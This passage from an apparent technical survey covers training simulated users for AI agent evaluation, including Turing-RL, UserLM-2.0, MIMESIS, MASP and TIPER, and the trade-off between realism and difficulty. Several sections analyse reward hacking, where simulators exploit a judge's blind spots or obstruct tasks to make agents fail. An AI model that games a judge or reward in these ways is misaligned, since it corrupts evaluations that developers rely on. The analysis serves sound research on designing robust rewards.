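The trained model was Qwen3-8B, which has about a fiftieth of the judge's parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on real messages, each paired with a generated explanation of why the person might have written it. They then trained it with GRPO, using four candidates per message, a small KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model, and a separate penalty for messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

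They trained one simulator for chats and another for Reddit. The chats came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. They tested the chat simulator on 880 messages from 128 people whose conversations had been left out of training, and the Reddit simulator on 267 comments by 102 people from two forums that had also been left out.

Two other methods started from the same fine-tuned model. Sim-RL rewards a message for having the same content as the real one, and Logprob-RL rewards reasoning that makes the real message more probable. The comparison also included the fine-tuned model without further training, the original Qwen3-8B, GPT-5, and the judge model playing the user.

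Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in testing. Turing-RL scored highest on both chats and Reddit, with a wide lead on chats. It scored about 4.3 out of 7 on chats and 3.7 to 3.8 on Reddit, depending on how its input described the user. GPT-5 and the large Qwen model did little better than the original Qwen3-8B because their messages were long and sounded like an assistant's. A model can therefore be useful for judging users even if it imitates them poorly.

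Turing-RL's messages rarely had the same content as the real ones. Content similarity was about 5% on chats and 3% on Reddit, roughly the same as for Sim-RL, which trains for similarity directly. Turing-RL doesn't reward a match because a person could say many different things at any point in a conversation, and these results support that reasoning.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message from a pair. Each simulator received 600 judgments per setting. The table shows how often people chose the generated message, with margins of error of about five or six points.

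| Simulator | Chats | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
| Sim-RL | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On chats, people picked Turing-RL's messages as the human's significantly more often than they picked those of the fine-tuned model or Sim-RL. On Reddit, Turing-RL beat the fine-tuned model but not Sim-RL. However, if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, the ideal result is 50%, which the other two simulators had already reached on chats. Turing-RL's result there was 57%, so people took it for the person more often than they recognized the real person.

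A result of 50% can also mean that the judges are poor. In a comparison on 50 users per setting, Sonnet 4.6 was in most cases at least as accurate as a majority vote of about six people. Turing-RL's improvement also held with human judges, but its messages may still have detectable flaws.

The researchers warn that if the judge has systematic blind spots, the simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more human. Testing with a different model helps only partly, because Sonnet 4.6 used the same criteria as the training judge and could share any blind spots those criteria create. Another of the paper's tests suggests that such blind spots exist. When Sonnet 4.6 rated how specific each message was to the conversation and the person, it rated chat messages from both Turing-RL and the large Qwen model higher than those people had actually written.

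Turing-RL has no reward for difficulty, and its judge would offer limited protection if one were added. Suppose a simulated customer falsely accuses the returns agent of refusing a refund. If her message would otherwise get 3.0 points and the real customer's message gets 2.8, the full penalty for an unfounded attack lowers her total to 2.25. Her score then drops from 4 to 3, and her reward from 0.5 to 0.33. If the simulator also received a reward of 1 whenever the agent failed, the accusation would increase its expected total reward as long as it raised the chance of failure by more than 17 percentage points. The loss, and therefore this threshold, would probably be larger in practice, because the instructions also require a low target score for misstating what the other person said.

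The judge also doesn't check whether a message makes sense for the task. The researchers tried the chat simulator on task-oriented conversations, where it again scored higher than Sim-RL and the fine-tuned model. In one conversation, a service tells a customer that it has found a luxury ride. The real customer asks when it will arrive. The customer simulated by Turing-RL asks for the pickup address, which a customer would normally know. The message sounds human, but it could confuse an agent that needs the customer to provide the address.

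### Human likeness and rationality

A judge can score rationality instead of human likeness. Liu and colleagues, for example, use a judge that scores each reply −1, 0 or 1 for how rational it is given the user's current mental state. Such a judge needs a description of what the user wants and believes, but no examples of how people write.

A judge of human likeness should accept some irrational replies. Suppose the returns agent has asked a customer for her order number three times, then offers a full refund and free collection. She only has to say yes, but she writes "forget it, ill keep it". Plenty of tired people would do this, so a judge of human likeness should accept it, though a judge of rationality should reject it because she gave up the money she came for. Conversely, a customer who compares the refund with store credit in four polished sentences and takes the better offer is rational,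 but few people write like that.

Whether the customer's behavior is judged rational also depends on how the developer describes her state. Leaving is irrational if she wants a refund, but rational if she mainly wants the conversation to end. Liu and colleagues have a separate model estimate the user's beliefs, desires and intentions from the conversation, so an error in that estimate can change the judgment.

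When simulated users are trained to be difficult, judging only their rationality or only their human likeness causes different problems. A judge of rationality alone rejects customers who give up because they are tired, so the agent never learns that it can lose a customer by asking for the same thing three times. If the judge checks only human likeness, a simulator rewarded for the agent's failure can walk away from every good offer, because each refusal looks human. Sharma and colleagues combine the two criteria. They accept frustration but tell the judge to penalize users who reveal the necessary facts while "avoiding realistic progress", which might still penalize the tired customer.

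### What only a corpus shows

A judge that reads one conversation can detect that a simulated customer contradicts herself, complains about something that didn't happen, or sounds like an assistant, but it can't determine how often the simulator produces such customers.

Showing the judge a real and a simulated conversation side by side doesn't solve this. Take the simulator that plays hostile customers 40% of the time and cooperative ones 30%, when the real shares are 2% and 80%. If one customer in a random pair is hostile and the other is cooperative, the hostile one is simulated 98% of the time. But if both conversations are believable, a judge that doesn't know these shares can't use this to pick out the simulated one.

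The developer could show the judge 20 real and 20 simulated conversations at once. About eight of the simulated customers would be hostile, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of the real ones would be. But a behavior that occurs in one in a thousand real conversations and one in a hundred simulated ones would usually appear in neither set. The judge would also have to count correctly, and in the rain example it misjudged the habits in seven short messages.

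A safer method is to have the judge label each conversation and let a program count the labels. Zhu and colleagues did this for their users' actions when evaluating DIAL. Some properties can be measured without a judge. Hathidara and colleagues measure how varied a user's vocabulary is, for example by the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, and report how many standard deviations it is from the average for real users. Simulators that their judges rated highly sometimes matched real users' vocabulary poorly, especially in conversations with many clarifying questions.

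A judge that reads the user's history gives the developer some control over how often each kind of customer appears. If the developer draws histories at random from the logs, about 2% will belong to hostile customers, and a simulator that follows the histories will play such customers about as often as they occur. A reward for difficulty would still push the simulator to make the other 98% more hostile. The judge could penalize the simulator when a customer with a friendly history starts swearing, but friendly customers may occasionally lose their temper, and one conversation doesn't show whether the simulator makes them do so too often.

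## Grounding users in logged goals and facts

The simulated customer who asked a ride service for her own pickup address sounded human, but any real customer in her place would have known the address. Grounding prevents such errors by fixing what a simulated user wants and knows before the conversation starts. In P(b | g, h), the probability of behavior b given a goal g and the conversation so far h, grounding fixes g and the facts that belong to it, while the simulator still chooses b.

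Cooperative, terse and hostile simulated users can all share one goal and one set of facts. For example, a grounded customer who is returning a bottle has a reason for the return and an order number that exists in the store's database. She can give the number in her first message, hold it back until the agent has asked twice, or give it along with insults. Developers can write the goals by hand, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench. If they take the goals from logs instead, simulated users have the same goals as real users, in roughly the same proportions.

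### One conversation, two versions of its goal

UserLM-2.0, the simulator from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, gets its goals from WildChat conversations. A language model reads the user's messages and writes a short, abstract summary of what the user wanted. The developers leave out the chatbot's replies, which could distort the summary. A stronger model then writes a detailed version with numbered sub-goals, one for each piece of information the user asked for or conveyed.

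One example in the developers' extraction prompt is a conversation with three user messages. The user asks whether a drug called allertine causes weight gain, then asks the same about antihistamines in general, and finally writes "how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days". The detailed version combines the two drug questions into one sub-goal, to find out whether certain drugs cause weight gain, and has a second sub-goal, to find out what cutting out sugar would do.

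The rest of this example is illustrative. The abstract version might describe a user who wants information about losing weight and how medicines affect weight, without mentioning allertine or sugar. The stronger model then rewrites the sub-goals so that someone who knows only the abstract version could reach them. They might become "ask whether a medicine can cause weight gain" and "ask how a change of diet affects weight". Without this rewriting, the simulator would have to guess that the user was thinking of sugar.

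The simulator receives only the abstract version. During training, a judge model reads the simulator's messages and counts how many of the rewritten sub-goals they convey. If the simulated user asks whether an asthma drug makes people put on weight, and later whether skipping breakfast helps, she has conveyed both sub-goals, although the real user asked neither question.

The developers hide the list of sub-goals from the simulator. If it had the list, it could cover every sub-goal by paraphrasing, and all conversations with the same goal would be much alike. With only the abstract version, it has to come up with the details itself, so one goal can lead to many different conversations. A simulator that just paraphrases the abstract version should get low coverage.

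### Rewards for covering the goal and then stopping

UserLM-2.0's reward is the sum of coverage, naturalness and termination scores, but it drops to zero if the conversation fails the quality check. The table shows the reward for the weight-loss goal, assuming the conversation passes the quality check and the discriminator classifies it as real.

| What the simulated user does | Coverage | Termination | Reward |
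|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only about a medicine, then ends the conversation | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Asks only about a medicine and never ends the conversation | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Asks about both and never ends the conversation | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Asks about both, then ends the conversation | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |

Leaving early is the worst choice, because it costs 0.2 and gives up the chance to cover the rest.

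The termination reward had a large effect for its size. When the developers trained a simulator without it, only 32.6% of conversations ended explicitly, compared with 82.8% for UserLM-2.0, and the share of valid conversations fell from 46.2% to 18.1%. Removing the coverage reward as well hardly affected coverage, which was 89.8% without either reward and 88.0% with both. The discriminator also reads the abstract goal, and real conversations always carry out the goal that the model extracted from them, so a simulated user who forgets half of the goal looks artificial.

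Sub-goals also let researchers measure how quickly users reveal what they want. In conversations with up to six user messages, real users conveyed 56% of their goal in the first message, while two assistants prompted to play users conveyed 70% to 77%. The simulator with only fine-tuning didn't front-load information this way, but it conveyed only 80% of the goal by the end, compared with 90% for UserLM-2.0.

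The training judge's counts are approximate, differing from a stronger model's labels by 0.77 sub-goals on average. By its count, real users in the validation set covered only 85.6% of their own sub-goals, even though those sub-goals came from the same conversations. With a stronger judge, the figure was 96.0% on the test set. Such errors affect the termination reward most, because the bonus requires the user to have covered every sub-goal. If the judge misses one, a simulated user who stops at the right moment loses 0.2 instead of gaining 0.2.

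Neither reward measures factual accuracy. This is acceptable in a chat about losing weight, where the simulator can choose any medicine, but a simulated customer who makes up an order number for a return will make any agent fail. UserLM-2.0's training conversations had no database or tools, so this problem didn't arise. A store could adapt the method by giving the simulator the exact order number, item and delivery date, and withholding only the list of sub-goals.

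Coverage alone also wouldn't stop a simulator from playing the impossible customer if it were rewarded for the agent's failures. Suppose the product return has four sub-goals, one of which is to give the order number. A customer who never gives it and never leaves loses 0.25 in coverage and the 0.2 termination bonus. If the agent fails with 10% of cooperative customers and always fails with this one, a reward of 1 for each failure adds 0.9 on average, so withholding the number would raise the simulator's average total reward by 0.45.

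### Simulated users who drift from their task

A simulator that is given a goal doesn't always stick to it. In the audit of τ-Trait by Xie and colleagues, simulated customers with preset character traits made task-critical errors in 244 of 872 conversations (28.0%). The audit used the standard for simulator errors from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench.

An impatient simulated customer at the returns desk might demand a manager and forget the bottle, or accept store credit when her goal requires a refund to her card. The program that checks the database then counts the outcome as the agent's failure, even though the simulator caused it. If every such error led to a failure and the agent failed in 17% of the remaining conversations, the measured failure rate would be 40%. More than two-thirds of those failures would come from the simulator's errors rather than the agent's.

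The 28% isn't a general rate for difficult users. In Xie and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-5.4 played customers with four hand-written difficult behaviors, and 0% to 21% of the failed conversations contained a task-critical error, depending on the task, behavior and agent. With the standard customer, the range was 0% to 17%. These figures cover only failed conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with the audit, but the error rate seems to depend at least as much on the benchmark and the models as on whether the customer is difficult.

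### Instructions that exaggerate behavior

A simulated customer can keep to its goal and facts and still behave unrealistically because the developer's description of its behavior isn't based on data. In *RealUserSim* (2026), Zhu, Tan and colleagues call one form of this problem Directive Amplification. *MIMESIS* summarizes their finding as follows: hand-written instructions produce exaggerated behavior, and the effect depends on which language model plays the user.

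A likely reason is that an instruction such as "you are impatient" doesn't specify when or how strongly the impatience should show, and the model receives it again before every message. The simulated customer may complain in every message, whereas a real one might write one curt line after a long wait and otherwise answer normally. An agent that trains with the simulated customer learns to handle constant complaints, which few customers make, and gets little practice at noticing a single curt line.

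Instructions don't always have this effect. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to express uncertainty and frustration, it overdid the uncertainty but produced fewer emotional messages than before.

Xie and colleagues found instructions for telecom customers that lowered a GPT-5.4 agent's success rate by 25.3 percentage points when GPT-5.4 also played the customer. With the same instructions, the drop was 4.9 points when Claude Sonnet 5 played the customer and 4.3 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Some of this difference was expected, since they had selected the instructions for their effect with GPT-5.4. They also didn't measure how faithfully each model followed the instructions. Still, a developer can't assume that a written persona will be equally difficult when a different model plays the user.

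RealUserSim instead bases its behavioral profiles on real interactions. Its test uses 600 WildChat conversations to compare simulated and real users on persona, style, technical competence, flow of information and pacing. MIMESIS applies this test to GPT-5.5, which matched the real user's persona in 99.3% of cases but the pacing in only 49.6%. A model can therefore match a user's persona and still reveal information or react at the wrong time.

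### Thirteen behaviors from users' reported thoughts

MIMESIS bases its difficult behaviors on ThoughtTrace, a dataset of conversations with chatbots in which users also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.6 read 2,155 of these conversations and marked instances of uncooperative behavior, supporting each with at least one quotation from the user's messages or thoughts. It then merged the labels into 13 categories. The examples in the table are invented.

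| Behavior | At the returns desk |
|---|---|
| Hidden evaluation criteria | Rejects store credit without ever having said that she wants cash |
| Shifting goalposts | Asks for free collection once the agent has approved the refund |
| Not cooperating with clarification | Answers one of the agent's two questions |
| Persisting with an infeasible request | Keeps asking for a refund after the agent has explained that the deadline has passed |
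| Underspecifying, then blaming | Writes "return bottle", then complains that the agent picked the wrong one of her two |
| Switching goals abruptly | Asks about another order before the return is complete |
| Stacking constraints | Rules out the post office after the agent suggests mailing the bottle |
| False premise | Claims that the bottle never arrived, although the records show that it did |
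| Impatience without information | Writes "wrong, hurry up" |
| Abandoning an unresolved request | Drops the return before confirming it |
| Self-contradiction | Describes the bottle as unopened, then complains that it leaked when she used it |
| Overloading | Asks for a return, two exchanges and a change of address in one message |
| Belittling or entitled pressure | Calls the agent useless and demands a refund |

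Hidden evaluation criteria were the most common, with 285 instances, followed by shifting goalposts with 94. (The paper puts hidden criteria at 40.7% of instances, which implies a total of about 700, but it also gives a total of 862.) Many hidden criteria would be hard to find in an ordinary log because users mentioned them only in their reported thoughts. For example, a log of the returns desk would show that a customer refused store credit, but it might not show why.

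The categories come less from the data than the word "derived" suggests. GPT-5.6 started from 16 categories the researchers supplied. It could suggest others but did so only four times, and later merged those four cases into existing categories. The data mostly served to merge three kinds of rudeness, drop topic drift (which never occurred), and count the rest. The resulting list is still better evidence than a purely hand-written one, because every remaining category has real examples.

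The developers trained the simulator on these behaviors using scenarios from ABCD, a customer-support dataset with customer records and service policies. Each scenario is paired with one of the 13 behaviors or a neutral condition. The simulator sends up to eight messages to a fixed support agent, starting after an identity check. The scenario's facts limit how the simulator can show the behavior. The customer must know any information she withholds, a false premise must contradict a recorded fact, and an infeasible request must conflict with a stated policy.

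A GPT-5.5 judge scores the behavior, its timing, the user's naturalness and consistency with the task. The reward is

reward = ( 2 × behavior + 1.5 × timing + naturalness + 0.5 × consistency ) / 5

The developers halve it if the simulator describes the behavior instead of acting it out. Before this training, 41% of the larger model's conversations had this fault, with messages that began with phrases like "as a frustrated customer, I will now". The fault largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

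Consistency with the task makes up only a tenth of the reward. A simulated customer who shows the behavior perfectly but ignores the scenario could still get 0.9, compared with 0.7 for one who respects every fact but acts at entirely the wrong time. A 0.25 increase in the behavior score can also make up for a complete loss of consistency. The penalty would be larger if the judge also lowered the behavior score, as it may when, for example, a false premise contradicts nothing on record. Even so, the developers note that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the simulator respected every constraint.

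Task consistency barely changed during training. On 195 test scenarios, it rose by 0.03 for the larger model and fell by 0.01 for the smaller one, while the scores for behavior and timing rose by 0.32 to 0.44. The simulator learned to be difficult without straying further from its task. However, it was rewarded for showing the assigned behavior, not for making the agent fail. A reward for making the agent fail would have given it a stronger incentive to ignore the facts.

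### Neutral customers as a control

A simulator trained only on difficult behavior could become difficult regardless of its instructions. To prevent this, the MIMESIS developers made a third of the behavior data neutral scenarios, in which the customer follows the scenario without any imposed behavior. On 49 neutral test scenarios, both models scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation at the end of training. The developers got this result without a KL penalty, which would have kept the simulator close to a reference model.

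The developers also trained a version of the larger model without the behavior scenarios. Adding the scenarios raised the score on RealUserSim's test from 92.3 to 94.0 and a version of the User-Sim Index without user ratings from 73.9 to 80.2. These results are stronger evidence than the gains in reward, because the simulator didn't train on either measure. On a third benchmark, where a judge had to tell simulated conversations from human ones, the scenarios brought the judge's accuracy only 2.3 points closer to chance, to about 89%.

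The neutral scenarios show that the simulator can switch difficult behavior off, but not how often it should be difficult. In training, two-thirds of the behavior scenarios were difficult, while a fifth of the example store's customers are. MIMESIS also cautions that its counts describe the annotated sample, not how common each behavior is among users in general. A store would have to estimate the frequencies from its own conversations and assign behaviors accordingly.

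### What logs leave out

Logs contain only what users stayed long enough to write. Suppose a customer types "return bottle", sees that the agent is asking for an order number, and closes the window. A model that extracts her goal from this message finds only one sub-goal, which she covered completely. It misses the reason she would have given and the refund she wanted, so her failed conversation becomes an easy task for the simulator. Customers who stopped using the chat after an earlier bad experience leave no new record.

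Removing such fragments creates a different bias. If half the store's terse customers leave before giving their order number, and the developer keeps only conversations with a complete goal, the share of terse customers falls from 18% to about 10%. UserLM-2.0's termination reward adds to the problem because it penalizes a simulated user for leaving early, which real users sometimes do. MIMESIS includes leaving early as one of its 13 categories and rewards the simulator for doing so when the scenario requires it.

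Extracted goals may also include aims that the real user developed during the conversation, because the extraction model sees all of the user's messages at once. The simulated user then has these aims from the start. In another example from UserLM-2.0's extraction prompt, someone asks whether quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism and later writes "So does it mean determinism is refuted?" The extracted goal includes an interest in the philosophical implications, although the person may have thought of them only after reading the answers. A different chatbot might never have prompted the follow-up question, but a simulated user who doesn't raise it loses coverage.

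A customer who first wants an exchange and then settles for a refund may end up with the recorded goal "get a refund". An agent that trains with that simplified goal gets less practice with customers who change their minds. A developer could keep some of this uncertainty by recording when each part of the goal first appears and what the agent wrote just before it. The simulator could then reveal a later wish only if the conversation gives the customer a reason to have it.

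Real conversations also contain private information. UserLM-2.0's developers warn that a simulator fine-tuned on user data may reproduce it, and recommend using realistic synthetic data or training methods that protect privacy. Abstract goals keep a customer's name and order number out of the simulator's instructions, but the model may still have memorized them from the messages it learned to imitate. A store can replace names, addresses and order numbers before training, but must then make the same replacements in the test database so that the simulated customer's facts still match the agent's records.

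## Combining realism and difficulty in one objective

KL penalties, discriminators, judges and logged goals each give some measure of how much a simulated customer differs from real ones. A developer who wants to make the simulator more difficult also has to decide how much realism to give up to make the agent fail more often. Developers commonly combine realism and difficulty in five ways.

| Form | What the developer maximizes | What can go wrong |
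|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | difficulty + λ × realism | Enough difficulty makes up for any loss of realism |
| Product or gate | difficulty × realism, or difficulty if realism is at least c and 0 otherwise | A realistic but easy customer earns no more than an impossible one |
| Constraint | average difficulty, provided that average realism is at least c | The simulator uses up all the unrealistic behavior the limit allows |
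| Reweighting | difficulty, by selecting among users already judged realistic | Selection multiplies the judge's mistakes |
| Realism first | realism alone; the developer then freezes the simulator and chooses which users it plays | The agent improves and the simulator doesn't |

Suppose a judge gives the store's cooperative customers a realism score of 1.0, and the agent fails with them 10% of the time. Terse customers score 0.9 and the agent fails with them 40% of the time, hostile ones score 0.7 with a 90% failure rate, and the customer who never gives her order number scores 0.2 with a 100% failure rate.

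With a weighted sum, the simulator plays whichever customer has the highest total. That is the impossible customer when λ is below 0.2, the hostile one between 0.2 and 2.5, the terse one between 2.5 and 3, and the cooperative one above 3. Except at the exact crossover points, no λ favors a mix of customers, because the judge scores each conversation separately. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it applies to the simulator's probabilities.

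Sharma and colleagues use a weighted sum with a very heavy weight. Their search for difficult instructions maximizes

score = −(share of subtasks the agent completes) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid)

A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one at most −5, so an invalid conversation always scores lower than a valid one. But the search compares average scores. A set of instructions that makes 4% of conversations invalid loses 0.2 points, and it still scores higher overall if it lowers the agent's completion rate by more than 20 percentage points. The search also has only 20 conversations per task for all its candidates, so it can easily miss a fault that appears in one conversation out of 25.

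A product of the two scores also gives the higher reward to the hostile customer, at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A gate that requires a realism score of at least 0.8 gives it to the terse one, but realism above that threshold does not increase the reward. Both forms also give zero whenever the agent succeeds, however realistic the customer was. If the agent handles every realistic customer in a group of eight and the gate rejects the others, all eight rewards are zero and the simulator learns nothing. In that case, the sum used by Sharma and colleagues still ranks the valid conversations above the invalid ones.

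A constraint on average realism can produce a mix of customer types. If the average has to be at least 0.8, the best simulator plays hostile and terse customers half the time each, and the agent fails in 65% of conversations. If the minimum is 0.6, it plays the hostile customer 80% of the time and the impossible one 20% of the time. The hostile customers are more realistic than the minimum requires, so the simulator can include some impossible ones and still meet the average. Applying the minimum to every conversation would rule out the impossible customers, but would again let the simulator play only hostile ones.

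Reweighting starts from a realistic simulator and keeps more of its difficult users, using the same formula as the optimum under a KL penalty. It can't create new ways to make the agent fail, so it is safer but less useful for finding unknown weaknesses. Its results depend heavily on the judge that approved the users. If 1% of the approved users are impossible to serve and the agent fails with 17% of the rest, the impossible ones make up 5.6% of the failures. Training only on failed conversations therefore makes the judge's mistakes more than five times as common in the training data.

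*MIMESIS*, which rewards a simulator for showing a requested behavior, is closest to the last form. A developer can freeze the simulator and decide how often to request each behavior. For example, a store could simulate a mix of 50% terse, 48% cooperative and 2% hostile customers, and the agent would fail with 27% of all customers. In the earlier example, the share of terse customers never rose above about 32% with any KL penalty.

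However, a frozen simulator can't find new weaknesses as the agent improves, and the agent may learn to exploit patterns in its behavior. The simulator's realism may also depend on the agent it talks with. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* used the same assistant model for training and testing, and cautions that a simulator should respond naturally to both the best assistants and poor ones.

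### Choosing the weight

A developer can train several simulators with different weights on realism and difficulty, then plot the agent's failure rate against each simulator's realism. Realism should be measured in a way that wasn't part of the reward, since the simulator may have learned to score well on the measure it was trained on. The developer can discard any simulator that is both easier and less realistic than another. Comparing the remaining ones shows how much realism is lost for each additional failure.

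Sharma and colleagues plot their simulated users in this way, but with validity instead of realism. The figures below are averages over three agents and three sets of tasks, calculated from their results. The hand-written users are versions of Shim and colleagues' four behaviors. Pass^4 is the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, counting only valid conversations.

| Simulated user | Agent's pass^4 | Valid on the first attempt |
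|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38% | 93% |
| Emotional | 35% | 84% |
| Tangential | 36% | 75% |
| Fragmented messages | 30% | 87% |
| Requests for unavailable services | 13% | 85% |
| Found by the search | 16% | 95% |

The emotional, tangential and fragmented users were easier and less often valid than the optimized users from the search, so these measures give no reason to choose them. Users who request unavailable services were slightly harder on average, but ten percentage points more of their conversations were invalid. The optimized users were valid slightly more often than the standard user, so making users harder had not reduced validity at this point. Plotting difficulty against human likeness instead of validity might give a different result, because a simulated user can supply every necessary fact and still sound like a machine.

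A developer could choose the weight at which the agent fails as often with simulated users as it does with people. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent failed in 36.4% of its conversations with people, so that would be the target rate. This is less arbitrary than the common method of picking the point where the curve bends, because the location of the bend depends on how the developer scales the axes.

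Meeting this target makes the simulator only as difficult as people. The target is also specific to one agent. If the agent improves and the developer keeps the simulator at 36.4%, the simulated users become harder than real ones, so someone has to measure the human rate again. A simulator can also match the total with the wrong mix of customers. In the KL example, a simulator based on a prompted assistant reached the store's 17% with three times too many hostile customers and fewer than half the terse ones. Comparing how common each kind of customer is, and the failure rate for each, would reveal this.

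For stress testing, the target can come from the most difficult real customers instead. In the store, terse and hostile customers make up the hardest fifth, and the agent fails with 45% of them. A developer can target this group by maximizing failure while keeping every behavior at most five times as common as in reality. Hostile customers can then rise from 2% to at most 10%, and terse ones fill the remaining 90%. The impossible customer, who is one in 10,000 in reality, can't exceed one in 2,000. With this cap, unlike with the KL penalty, most of the training is with terse customers. None of the methods described below uses the cap, which requires a good estimate of how common each behavior is.

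### MASP pays the user to resist and to be rational

Liu and colleagues train the simulated user and the agent against each other using Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play (MASP). The agent tries to change the user's mind or mood in at most eight exchanges. In Persuasion for Good (P4G), it asks for a donation to the charity Save the Children. In ESConv it gives emotional support, in EmpatheticDialogues it responds to someone's feelings, and in CraigslistBargain it negotiates with a seller.

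After each exchange, a frozen model estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with numbers for her receptivity, confidence and mood. MASP combines these into a vector z. The researchers also describe a target state z* for each task. For P4G, it is a user who trusts the charity and intends to donate now. Leaving out a scaling of the coordinates, the user's progress after t exchanges is

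s_t = (z_t − z_0) · (z* − z_0) / |z* − z_0|²

This is 0 in her starting state z_0 and 1 at the target. The agent's reward is the change in progress, Δs, minus a penalty for misjudging the user's state. The user's reward is

reward = −Δs + w × q

where q is 1 if a judge considers her reply rational and −1 if it doesn't. (It is 0 if the program can't read the judge's answer.) Training also applies a KL penalty toward a user model fine-tuned on human dialogues, with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.1.

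The judge's instructions define rationality as changing one's mind when given a concrete and honest reason, and reasonably resisting otherwise. The table shows the rewards if yielding means moving 0.3 of the way to the target. Liu and colleagues set w to 0.5 on P4G and to zero on the other three tasks, so the reward on those three doesn't include rationality.

| Agent's message | User's reply | Reward on P4G | Reward on the other tasks |
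|---|---|---|---|
| No good reason | Refuses | +0.5 | 0 |
| Good reason | Refuses | −0.5 | 0 |
| Good reason | Yields | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| No good reason | Yields | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that the user is rewarded for "yielding when change is genuinely justified". This is true for a single reply on P4G. After a good reason, yielding earns 0.5 − Δs and refusing earns −0.5, so yielding earns a higher reward unless one reply would move the user all the way to the target. But the user earns the most by yielding as little as the judge will accept. Moving 0.05 instead of 0.3 raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.45.

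The incentive is weaker over a whole conversation, because training also credits each reply with later rewards, discounted by 3% per turn. Suppose that in the third exchange the agent gives a reason good enough to move the user the remaining 0.6 to the target. If training conversations end when the user agrees, as they do in evaluation, she gets −0.1 for yielding and no later rewards. Refusing loses her 0.5 but leaves five more exchanges. If the agent offers no further good reasons and the judge accepts her later refusals, she gains another 2.3, for a total of 1.8. If the agent repeats its reason and the judge rejects every refusal, her total is −2.8. She therefore learns to yield only if the agent keeps repeating its reason and the judge still takes it into account.

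It isn't clear that the judge sees the earlier reason. In the paper's description of the evaluation, the judge reads the whole dialogue, but the printed prompt includes only the task, the user's current mental state and the latest exchange. Unless the estimated mental state reflects the earlier reason, a judge with that prompt could accept a refusal that ignores it.

### Whether MASP's users yield when they should

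Human annotators labeled 443 user replies from 100 P4G conversations and were uncertain about 4.1% of them. They agreed with the judge on 91.8% of the other 425, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.80. If the judge and the annotators labeled replies irrational equally often, these figures imply that about 29% of the replies were irrational and that the judge accepted about one in seven of those the annotators considered irrational. That error rate is higher than the overall disagreement rate of 8.2%.

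The annotators also saw the estimated mental state, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right. In a separate audit, people rated the belief, desire and intention labels at 4.55 to 4.62 out of 5. But those labels came from GPT-4o, while the rewards use estimates from a smaller model trained on them.

Liu and colleagues report a rationality-constrained success rate, which counts a success only if the average q up to that point is at least 0.7. A success within six exchanges doesn't count if even one reply is irrational. On P4G, 65% of the MASP agent's successes with the imitation user met the 0.7 threshold, compared with 72% with the adversarially trained user. The share was higher with the trained user in five of six comparisons across three agents and two model sizes. This suggests that the trained user gives in without a good reason somewhat less often. It doesn't show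 whether the user also refuses good reasons, because the measure leaves out the rationality of failed conversations. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the trained user yields after a good reason.

The next table gives success rates, in percent, for the larger of the two models. The supervised agent had no self-play training. Liu and colleagues label the users "soft" and "hard" but reverse the labels on CraigslistBargain, so the table identifies users by training method instead.

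| Task | MASP agent, imitation user | MASP agent, adversarially trained user | Supervised agent, imitation user | Supervised agent, adversarially trained user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4G | 85.9 | 78.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| ESConv | 99.0 | 100 | 46.7 | 39.0 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 9.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| CraigslistBargain | 62.1 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 64.6 |

On P4G, the trained user was harder, but only by four to seven points. On ESConv, the trained user lowered success in only one of six comparisons, and agents usually succeeded with it in fewer turns. The success rule may explain part of this, because it counts any user who feels somewhat better as a success. In one run with the smaller model, 194 of 195 successes were users who felt somewhat better. The trained user was rewarded for staying away from a target mental state, but this apparently didn't prevent the separate success judge from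 rating it as feeling better.

On CraigslistBargain, training meant to make the seller harder made it easier. The learned seller accepted deals favorable to the buyer more often than the seller that only imitated people, so Liu and colleagues call the imitation seller the hard user. The learned seller's concessions were also mostly irrational, with only 11% of the MASP agent's successes meeting the rationality condition, compared with 42% with the imitation seller. Since w was zero on this task, the result isn't evidence against the rationality reward. But adversarial training can produce an easier and less rational user, so a developer has to measure difficulty after training.

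MASP's agent did better than the alternatives on P4G, succeeding with 78.8% of the hard users. That was 17 points more than an agent with the same planning rules but no adversarial self-play (95% confidence interval 5 to 29 points). However, it relied on task-specific rules for opening the conversation and asking for a commitment. Without those rules, its success rate was 62.6%, compared with 57.6% for the supervised agent. Liu and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained by the same method against a frozen user, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the user's resistance.

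Persuasion also differs from the returns desk because a person may have good reasons never to donate, so resisting the agent can be rational. A customer returning a bottle, however, wants the same outcome as a competent agent. If her reward is the negative of the agent's progress, she earns it by obstructing her own refund, which a judge of rationality should flag almost every time. MASP's reward would suit a customer who resists a bad offer, such as store credit when she is owed cash.

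### TIPER limits the search to intact tasks

Xie and colleagues use a constraint in their method, TIPER. It searches for a persona that lowers the agent's average score as much as possible while the simulated user keeps to the goal, the facts and the rules in at least a fraction 1 − ε of conversations. In the formal objective, only conversations without violations are scored, so the violations that the constraint allows do not help to lower the average.

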